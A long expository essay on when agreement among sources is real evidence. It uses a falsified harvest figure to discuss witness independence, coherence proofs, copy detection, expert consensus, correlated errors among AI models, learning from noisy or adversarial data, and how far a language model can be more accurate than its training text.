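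Suppose the harvest could have been any of 100 figures, from 3.1 to 13.0 million tonnes in steps of 0.1 million, all equally likely beforehand. Two independent witnesses each give a wrong figure 70% of the time, and each of the 99 wrong figures is equally likely. The probability that both give the true figure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The probability that both give the same false figure is 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 99, or about 0.5%. So when the witnesses agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 30% for either witness alone.

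The same calculation can be done with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A witness names a given figure with probability 0.3 if the figure is true and about 0.007 if it is false, so the ratio is about 42. Ratios from independent witnesses multiply, so two witnesses who name the same figure give a ratio of about 1,800. The odds that the figure is true start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 18 to 1 after both have named it.

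Now suppose both witnesses are newspapers that would print 10.0 million tonnes whether or not it was true. Their reports are equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The probability that the ministry's figure is true stays at 1%, however many such newspapers print it.

Even fully independent witnesses can mislead if their errors favour one answer. Suppose each still names the true figure 30% of the time, but half of all errors now fall on 10.0 million whenever that figure is false. A witness then says "10.0 million" with probability 0.35 when it is false and only 0.3 when it is true. If two witnesses agree on 10.0 million, its probability therefore falls slightly, from 1% to about 0.7%. If they agree on 6.0 million, that figure becomes almost 99% probable, because few mistaken witnesses would have named it. Two reports of an unpopular figure can thus be stronger evidence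 than any number of reports of a popular one, provided that the hearer knows which answer the errors favour.

### The effective number of sources

Most real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for such cases, because neighbours tend to give similar answers to an interviewer. If *n* sources all have the same correlation *r* between their errors, their average is as precise as the average of

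n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources. The correlation is 0 when the errors vary independently and 1 when they vary exactly together. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which for correlated errors is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as for independent ones.

Even with r as low as 0.1, 1,000 documents count as only about 10 independent ones, and so do a million. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, states that the effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/r, however many are added.

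The formula can still overstate how much agreement is worth, because it accounts for how errors vary together but not for an error that every source shares equally. Suppose every newspaper sends its own reporter into the fields, then adds 4 million tonnes to his estimate to please the ministry. The reporters' own errors might be uncorrelated, so r would be 0 and 1,000 newspapers would count as 1,000 independent sources. Their average would still be very close to 10 million tonnes, which is 4 million too high.

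### What Olsson and Bovens and Hartmann proved

Coherence is a broader kind of agreement, in which claims support one another. For example, reports of a large harvest, full grain trains and busy flour mills cohere. Coherentist philosophers hold that beliefs are justified by how they fit together. The witness case has become the standard test of how far coherence can justify a belief.

Lewis thought that agreement helps only if each report has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that independent witnesses need no initial credibility, because truth would eventually be the only explanation of their agreement. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and in 2002 Erik Olsson gave a more general proof against it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If a report on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, its likelihood ratio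 is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports have a combined ratio of 1, and their agreement also leaves the probability unchanged.

For example, if two people each choose one of the 100 harvest figures at random and both choose 6.0 million, that figure is no more probable than before. But agreement among independent witnesses is evidence if they are even slightly more reliable than chance. If each witness is right 2% of the time instead of 1%, ten independent witnesses who agree are right about 92% of the time.

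In Olsson's proof, "independent" means that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one report doesn't help us predict the other. Lewis used a weaker notion of independence, and Olsson later observed that under it, reports that have no credibility individually can sometimes support a claim together.

Later proofs concern the more ambitious idea that, all else being equal, more coherent stories are more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) considered measures of coherence that depend only on the probabilities of the reported claims. They found pairs of three-claim stories in which one story is more probable when the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more probable when they are more reliable. A coherence measure that doesn't take reliability into account ranks each pair the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson (2005) reached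 a similar result using two witnesses who report the same claim.

The harvest example shows this reversal. Suppose each witness either knows the truth and reports it, or knows nothing and guesses in proportion to the initial probabilities. In one case, both witnesses say the harvest was exactly 10.0 million tonnes. In the other, both say only that it exceeded 8 million, which is true of half the 100 figures. The table gives the probability that their shared claim is true in each case.

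| Shared claim | Each witness has a 5% chance of knowing | Each witness has a 30% chance of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10.0 million tonnes | 28% | 95% |
| More than 8 million tonnes | 55% | 78% |

When two unreliable witnesses agree, a vague claim is more likely to be true than an exact one, because it was more probable to begin with. The reverse holds for more reliable witnesses, because two people who were guessing would rarely give the same figure. Someone who looks only at how well the two reports agree can't tell which case applies.

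Defenders of coherence have replied in several ways. Huemer now considers his 1997 argument mistaken and proposes different definitions of independence and of lacking credibility, under which agreement between such witnesses can raise a claim's probability. He shows only that this is possible. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that the witness results do not refute coherentism, because coherentists can accept that sources have individual credibility. Paul Thagard and Ted Poston prefer to assess coherence by how well claims explain one another and doubt that probability theory is the right test.

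One can accept the proofs and still make a more modest case for coherence. Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent of two sets of claims is usually also the more probable. That would make coherence a useful rule of thumb, which seems closest to how people actually use it. Olsson himself adds that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

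None of these replies supports the ministry's figure. The proofs assume independent witnesses who each have some credibility, which favours coherence. But freight and flour figures that officials have adjusted to match the harvest claim are not independent, and they fit together equally well whether the harvest was 10 million tonnes or 6 million.

### Telling a truthful majority from a lying one

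A learner might try to avoid the problem by estimating each source's accuracy. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical model that estimates how accurately people label the same items when nobody knows the correct labels. Roughly, the procedure starts with an initial estimate of the correct labels, uses it to estimate how often each person errs, uses those error rates to improve the labels, and repeats until little changes.

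In the model, agreement alone cannot show whether the majority is right, because mostly inaccurate sources would agree as often as mostly accurate ones. Suppose two newspapers answer yes to a yes-or-no question and a third answers no. If the truth is yes and each newspaper is right 80% of the time, this pattern has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. If the truth is no and each newspaper is right only 20% of the time, the two that said yes are wrong and the third is right, which also has probability 12.8%.

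The same holds for any number of newspapers and questions. Swapping every true answer for its opposite and every accuracy of 80% for 20% leaves the probability of each pattern of replies unchanged. A country with mostly truthful newspapers and a country with mostly lying ones can therefore produce identical records. More data will make the two groups of newspapers easier to distinguish, but will not show which group is telling the truth.

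In practice, people break the symmetry by assuming that most sources do better than chance, but P1 puts that assumption in doubt. They can also test sources on questions with known answers. If the majority says that Paris is the capital of Germany, it becomes more plausible that the majority is lying. This test helps only if sources are about as honest on the known questions as on the unknown ones, and a newspaper that reports football scores accurately may still lie about the harvest.

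### How shared mistakes reveal copying

False reports spread by copying in free countries too. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009). A reader who counts such reports needs to know how many originated independently.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) detect copying by looking at the mistakes that sources share. Two good encyclopedias will give many of the same true dates without copying, but they are unlikely to give the same wrong date by chance. Suppose that if one of the two witnesses above copies, it takes 80% of its answers from the other. By Dong and colleagues' formulas, a shared true answer is then about 3 times as probable if one witness copies as if neither does, and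 a shared false answer is about 113 times as probable.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five. Two others copy from a fourth and add a few errors of their own. A simple majority vote accepts the copied mistakes and gets three of the five employers wrong.

Recognising shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are false, which is what the vote was supposed to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate which sources depend on each other and which answers are true together. Their program first calculates which sources probably depend on each other, gives copied votes less weight, and picks provisional answers. It then uses those answers to recalculate the dependence. In the example, the estimated probability of copying between the two sources that share only true answers falls from 87% to 18%, while it stays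 high among the three that share false ones. The program then gets four of the five employers right, and weighting the sources by their estimated accuracy corrects the fifth.

The method relies on independent sources being more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. Dong and colleagues also warn that a source with many copies can win the first round of voting, and the program may then treat that source's mistakes as true and miss the copying. This could easily happen with the harvest, where the ministry's figure has nearly all the votes.

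Smaller mistakes might still show that the newspapers share a source. If 30 of them misspell the same village and print the same table of provinces with the same arithmetic error, they almost certainly do. A careful reader would then count them as one report rather than 30 confirmations, leaving one source for 10 million tonnes and one, the émigré newspaper, for 6 million. The reader would not yet know how large the harvest was.

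### When an expert consensus signals knowledge

Experts also rely on shared textbooks, data and colleagues, so full independence is too strict a requirement for a scientific consensus. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, proposed a weaker one: a second expert's agreement adds weight only to the extent that it is more likely if the first expert is right than if the first is wrong. This is the likelihood ratio again, applied to people's reasons for agreeing. Followers who believe whatever a guru tells them would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence.

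Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), objects that scientists who criticise each other's work and divide it among themselves often reach better conclusions than isolated researchers, even though their views depend on one another. He asks instead whether shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He thinks it is when three conditions hold to a sufficient degree:

- The experts share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they really agree about the same thing.
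- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the conclusion.
- The group is socially diverse, which makes a common interest or prejudice a less likely explanation.

These conditions allow some dissent, so Miller counts it as a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, although a few scientists deny it. They also rule out some agreements that look impressive from outside. His example is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. According to the historian John Beatty, the geneticists who drafted it hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would claim the subject for themselves and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

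Coercion is an even simpler explanation of agreement. Aviezer Tucker, whose account Miller discusses, requires that a consensus be uncoerced. His example is the Soviet biologists who accepted Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation when opponents risked being sent to the Gulag. Miriam Solomon worries that scientists with quite different biases may reach the same conclusion by accident, one from ideology and another from pride. Diversity makes a single common bias less likely, but different biases can still happen to favor the same conclusion.

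The newspapers' agreement about the harvest fails Miller's test because the newspapers share one piece of evidence, the ministry's release, and one strong interest, staying open. A consensus among farm managers, railway clerks and millers would meet the test much better. But applying the test requires knowing how the agreement came about, and a pile of articles that give the same figure may contain very little information about that.

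### AI systems as witnesses

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the mistakes of AI models from different companies overlap a great deal. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated, as they were for Lewis's witnesses.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. Pairs among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Pairs among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed, which suggests that greater accuracy alone will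 not make models better checks on each other.

A more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found an even larger overlap in wrong answers. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

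*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for nine equally good independent judges.

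Hard questions lead everyone to make errors. Kohli allowed for this by sorting the items by how much people disagreed about them, but difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from what independent voting would achieve. A finer sorting explained 13.5%. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy did little better than simply counting them, closing at most 11% of the gap even with access to the correct answers. The answers treated as correct were those that most of 100 human annotators chose, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

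Enlarging a panel of models adds very little evidence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on right-or-wrong errors in three similar tasks. Because the strongest models duplicated one another's errors, replacing one or two of them with individually weaker models in panels of five or seven made the errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

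Agreement across all answers, right and wrong, is a less direct measure of independence. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models' outputs, which would make them equivalent to about 1.6 independent models. But accurate models also agree because they are right, so the 1.6 figure probably understates how much independent evidence the five provide.

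A model's confidence may not reveal a shared mistake either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to stick to it when asked repeatedly. The sample is small and the comparison exploratory, but the result fits the larger studies.

None of these tests involved an official falsehood, where the overlap could well be greater. Models trained on much the same web pages are more like 15 readers of the same newspapers than 15 witnesses to a harvest. Asking several of them can still expose scattered errors, but it is a poor check on a figure they all learned from the same ministry.

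AI-written text can carry this dependence back into the corpus. Suppose a chatbot that has learned the ministry's figure writes 1,000 school essays and travel guides, and some of them end up in the next model's training text. They add documents but no new observation of the harvest. Using several competing chatbots would not make the documents independent if the chatbots had all learned the same figure. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that found that, on creative tasks, models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

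Adding such text can even make a simple average less reliable. Suppose 1,000 documents have an average correlation of 0.1, and adding 1,000 AI-written ones raises it to 0.2. The effective number of sources then falls from about 10 to about 5. A learner that recognised the copies could avoid this loss by giving them less weight. But chatbots can rephrase the same claim endlessly, so a search for copied sentences would miss many of the copies. The shared false figure might still help identify them, but only if it was known to be false.

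## Whether a model can be more accurate than the text it learned from

According to P3, a learner cannot separate true from false better than its sources do. Suppose only 40 of 100 documents give the true figure for the harvest, 6 million tonnes. The other 60 give ten different wrong figures, with six documents for each. The true figure is still the most common, so a learner that picks the most common figure gets the harvest right, even though most of its documents are wrong. If all 60 give the ministry's figure of 10 million instead, the same learner gets the harvest wrong.

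The documents are right 40% of the time in both cases, so their accuracy alone does not determine the learner's. The learner succeeds as long as no single wrong figure is more common than the true one. Condorcet's theorem requires sources that are right more than half the time, but when there are many possible answers, sources that are right much less often can be enough.

Picking the most common figure also works better here than taking an average. The wrong figures in the first case are all too high, which raises the average of the 100 documents to 8.25 million tonnes. When errors fall mostly in one direction, they bias the average, but the most common figure can still be correct.

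### Learning from random mistakes

Computer scientists have studied the first case for decades as the problem of noisy labels. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "7" for a picture of a handwritten 7. In the late 1980s, Angluin and Laird proposed a simple model in which every example starts with its correct label and a random process then changes some labels, each independently of the others. If there are only two possible labels, many learning methods can still reach any desired accuracy as long as the process changes fewer than half of the examples' labels. When it changes exactly half, each label is equally likely to be right or wrong and no amount of data helps, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains.

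When the error rate is just below one half, learning is possible but needs much more data. If independent yes-or-no answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority of about 100 answers is right 98% of the time. If each is right only 51% of the time, the same reliability takes about 10,000 answers.

A model can tolerate more mistakes in its training data when they are spread over more wrong answers. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as their data grow, as long as the mistakes are evenly spread and their share is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible answers. The harvest example has eleven figures, so the limit is 10/11, or about 91%. If 10 of the 100 documents gave the true figure and 9 gave each of the wrong ones, the true figure would still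 be the most common.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how far this works in practice. They added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of pictures of handwritten digits. Some random labels are right by luck, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. A network trained on this mixture still recognised 91% of new digits.

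The researchers also made some wrong labels more common than others, since people tend to confuse particular things. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Noisier data required more clean examples. The network needed 2,000 to reach 90% accuracy with 10 noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 with 50 noisy labels per clean one.

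The size of a national harvest is harder to learn from noisy text than handwritten digits are from noisy labels. A picture of a 7 looks like thousands of other 7s, so a network can combine the evidence from all their labels. The size of last year's harvest is a single fact, like a person's birthday, and a model can't work it out from other examples. The model mostly depends on how often documents repeat each figure. Rolnick and colleagues also assume that labelling errors arise by chance, which is reasonable for careless labelling but not for a ministry that may falsify its figures deliberately.

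### Choosing the most probable answer

A language model that had perfectly learned the first set of documents would give 6 million tonnes a probability of 40%. Whether it then answered correctly would depend on a setting called *temperature*, which controls how the program chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each answer as often as its probability implies, so it outputs "6 million" 40% of the time. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable answer.

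A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This raises the true figure's probability from 40% to about 82% when the wrong figures are scattered, but lowers it to about 31% when all the wrong documents agree on 10 million.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of P3. It shows that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't do better than the best of the sources it learned from, which the paper calls transcendence, if all the sources write equally often about every question. A model that fits their text perfectly gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the sources give it. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best one. The proof fails at low temperatures, because choosing the most probable answer amounts to a vote among the sources.

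The team tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on written records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or any indication of which moves were good. One model saw only games by players rated 1000 or lower, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. They then rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a chess program, at several strengths.

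At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. At high temperatures, they did not outperform the players they learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues propose that weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of the blunders. The measurements fit this explanation, since lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

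Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. Players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups, so there may have been fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only positions that occurred often, and three groups of players are too few to rule out other causes. They also caution that the models only removed errors, and the results do not show a model finding something no human expert could have found.

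### Sources that know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that used facts instead of chess moves. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each had some true and some false beliefs about it. In one test, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text from 100 of these experts. When the model gave its most probable answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to that of a single expert.

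Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, so a vote will not always work. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 30% of questions about codes, while a cryptographer is right about 90% of questions about codes and 30% of legal ones. Each is right 60% of the time overall. The accuracy of a model that simply reproduces their text depends on who writes about what:

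| Who writes about each subject | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| The specialist writes 90% of the text | 84% |
| Both write equally | 60% |
| The other person writes 90% of the text | 36% |

In Abreu and colleagues' simulations of specialists, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew.

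The harvest is like the last row of the table. Farm managers and railway clerks know the most about the harvest but publish very little, while the ministry and the newspapers write nearly all the text. An authority can create this situation without inventing more falsehoods, by stopping the people who know from publishing.

A model may also be able to combine facts that appear only in separate sources. In a harder test, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required one fact from each of two experts. A larger model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that relied on simple word associations. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Similarly, a model might multiply one document's count of grain wagons by another's figure for how much a wagon carries to get a total that neither document gives.

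### True answers against consistent errors

In the harvest calculation, the outcome depends on how often each answer appears, so it doesn't show whether training favours true answers when false ones are equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In others, all the errors for each type of problem came from one false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

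Researchers usually test for such a preference by checking whether the model gives a higher probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. This test is biased when there are several ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability.

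Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have appeared and measured the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus scores exactly 50%. The table compares this measure with one that counts only the error that appeared in the corpus.

| Parameters | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the corpus | Share against a consistent false rule |
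|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

For the largest of these models, the correct solution's share against random errors was 9 points above 50%. When only one error was counted, its share was 27.6 points above 50%. In the usual test, the correct solution won 87.4% of comparisons, which is 37.4 points above 50%. The two pairwise methods therefore overstated the effect by a factor of three to four.

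Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores against random errors are not good evidence that they favoured errors. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the corpus, the smallest model scored only 64.1%, while a perfect model would have scored 100%. On a second corpus, built differently, the largest model scored 59.4%, and the effect was already visible at 12 million parameters.

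Against a consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any size. Its shares were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions tended to be shorter and models assign higher probability to shorter text. For solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The model favored consistent errors when they were more common than correct solutions. When 40% of solutions were correct and 60% were consistently false, the same proportions as in the harvest example, it considered the false solution more probable in 72% of pairs. When only 20% were correct, it did so in 90% of pairs. A pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors had less effect, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for each correct solution, the largest model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability,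 compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

Krestnikov originally attributed the preference for correct solutions to compression. A correct rule is short, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so training might favour the rule because it takes less to store. The main evidence was an experiment with several false rules. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the share of pairs won by the correct solution rose from 47% to 79%. But the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. It won more pairs only because the second rule split the probability of the errors between two answers. Another experiment, which made a false rule longer and longer, failed for a similar reason. The revised paper withdraws both as evidence and treats compression as the idea behind the experiments rather than a demonstrated mechanism.

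A false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution was also consistent, yet the largest model assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct solution. A consistent false rule therefore does not always prevent a model from favoring the correct solution, and Krestnikov does not know which other property of a rule matters.

This preprint has a single author. Its models are far smaller than commercial ones, although some runs with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and consistent errors. Nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics problems, but in a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, models also failed to favour the original text over a version with consistent substitutions, such as replacing every mention of France with Japan. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, the results give no reason to expect training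 to favour the true harvest figure over a single false one that appears as often.

### When an adversary chooses the errors

A ministry can do more than repeat a number, because it can choose which facts to falsify and how. Learning theory covers the worst case by imagining an adversary who knows the truth and how the learner works. In 1993, Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published a limit on what any learner can achieve against such an adversary. In their model, each example is genuine with a fixed probability, and otherwise the adversary supplies whatever it likes. A learner can guarantee an error rate below e only if the adversary's share of the examples is below

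e / (1 + e)

For an error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. For an error rate of 1%, it is about 0.99%.

The proof constructs two situations that look exactly the same to the learner. Suppose a learner has to work out which farms met their grain quota, using a list of farms that supposedly met it and a list of farms that supposedly missed it. Farms on the plains always meet the quota and farms in the marshes always miss it. Either the river farms met it and the hill farms missed it, or the other way round. The lists contain the following entries:

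| List | Plains | Marsh | River | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the quota | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed the quota | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

If the river farms met the quota, the ministry forged the 10 hill entries on the first list and the 10 river entries on the second. If the hill farms met it, the ministry forged the 10 river entries on the first list and the 10 hill entries on the second. The lists are identical either way, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 10 of the 100 genuine entries on each list, an error rate of 10%. The forged entries make up 10 of the 110 on each list, or 9.1%, which is exactly Kearns and Li's limit. Longer lists with the same proportions would not help, and *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that the limit holds however many examples the learner has.

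Random errors are far less harmful than errors chosen by an adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient methods can reach any level of accuracy when random noise changes any fixed share of labels below one half, but that the share of the data an adversary controls essentially sets a minimum error rate.

Kearns and Li also show that, for a broad class of problems, a small amount of hostile data does only limited damage to a learner's average accuracy. If the adversary's share of the data is below e/4 and the sample is large enough, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest conflicts with its data will probably have an error rate below e. However, finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing time.

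A model's average accuracy can hide complete failure on one subject. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 about the harvest, and a ministry has forged 950 of them. The forgeries make up less than 0.1% of the corpus. A model trained on it could answer nearly all questions correctly and still be wrong about the harvest every time.

### What a little trusted data can do

Most of the harvest documents are hostile, a share far beyond Kearns and Li's limit. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) examines what a learner can still achieve in such cases. If half the data are genuine and the other half are the same except for a large shift, no method can tell which half is genuine, but a learner can report both possibilities. This approach, called *list-decodable learning*, produces a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be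 accurate.

The list can be short because hostile data can do harm in only limited ways. Hostile data that resemble the genuine data can change the answer only a little, and hostile data that are very different form a separate group that the learner can detect. When 5% of the data are genuine, the whole set can contain at most 20 separate groups of that size, so a list of about 20 candidates may be enough.

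The guarantee depends on the genuine data not being too widely scattered, and it weakens as their share falls. For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues' bound on the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the genuine share, so the bound doubles when that share falls from 20% to 5%.

A small amount of trusted data can then identify the right candidate, an approach Charikar and colleagues call *semi-verified learning*. The number of trusted examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a list of 400 needs only about twice as many as a list of 20. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can still learn simple threshold rules when most of the people labelling its data are hostile. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so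 even the best candidate on the list is imprecise.

Charikar and colleagues define trusted data as examples that are guaranteed to come from the same source as the genuine ones. For pictures of digits, someone can check a few labels by eye. For this year's harvest, inspectors whom the ministry cannot punish could weigh the grain in a dozen randomly chosen districts. If those districts produced about 60% of what the ministry reported for them, 6 million tonnes would be a much more plausible total than 10 million. The choice has to be random because, if the ministry picked the districts, the inspectors could weigh every sack correctly and still support the false figure.

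A historian cannot weigh the grain from a harvest eighty years ago, but might use granary ledgers and railway records instead, because clerks needed accurate numbers to do their work and did not expect the public to read them. These records do not fully meet the definition of trusted data, since someone decided which ones to keep and may have destroyed the most embarrassing ones. They would not need to be very precise, though, because a historian could still distinguish a harvest of 6 million tonnes from one of 10 million using a ledger with an error of 10%.

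Some political claims allow a similar check. A secret survey of a random sample could test the claim that most citizens support the government, if people believed the survey was secret. No such check can settle a dispute over what counts as a democracy, because choosing "trusted" examples for a model would mean choosing a definition of democracy.

Well-informed raters in post-training can play a similar role to trusted data, and a few raters might be enough if the model has already learned both figures from its corpus. But if the émigré newspaper had never existed, 6 million might not be among the model's candidate answers.

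### Where P3 holds

P3 is false as a general claim, as the digit and chess experiments show, but a narrower version holds. A learner has no good basis for choosing the true answer when most documents give the same false answer, nothing else in the corpus conflicts with it, and no trusted data are available. The learner may do worse than its sources, because choosing the most probable answer removes the true minority answer along with the random mistakes.

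Whether a falsehood meets these conditions depends on how well the authority has coordinated it. If a ministry lets every newspaper invent its own inflated figure, the true figure of 6 million may still be the most common answer, even if most of the newspapers lie. The true figure loses that advantage when the ministry makes everyone print the same false one. The narrower version of P3 therefore applies best to exact official numbers on subjects where few outsiders can publish, and much less well to subjects that many people write about independently from their own knowledge.

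## Whether models can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones

A model that cannot check a claim directly can still weigh it by the reliability of its source. Suppose 95 sentences repeat a ministry's figure for the harvest and five give a different figure from an émigré newspaper. If the model had evidence that the ministry often lied and the newspaper rarely did, it could give the five sentences more weight than the 95. The difficulty is working out which source is more reliable without already knowing the size of the harvest.

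### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts' answers. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge collapsed is in this position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might still have:

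- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other experts' assessments of the two, including their qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past record of being right

An authority that controls qualifications and publication can make several of these useless. If the ministry funds the universities, a degree in agronomy may show little more than that its holder never contradicted the ministry. Agreement among the agronomists adds little if they follow the ministry whether it is right or wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle about such followers holds in general, but he accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea.

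A novice who can't judge two experts' premises can still notice when one answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one, since a well-coached speaker can look better informed than she is. The novice also has to see both sides of the debate for this to work. If the state press prints a ministry's long refutations of an émigré newspaper but none of the newspaper's replies, the ministry will seem to win.

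Evidence about a source's interests remains more reliable, because the ministry can hardly hide that it is reporting on its own success. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. However, the émigré newspaper may also have a motive, since a failed harvest would embarrass the government it opposes.

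Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a claim only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to assess later, so a novice can judge some of an expert's past answers without the expertise that this seems to require. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to see the answer. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for the people they train.

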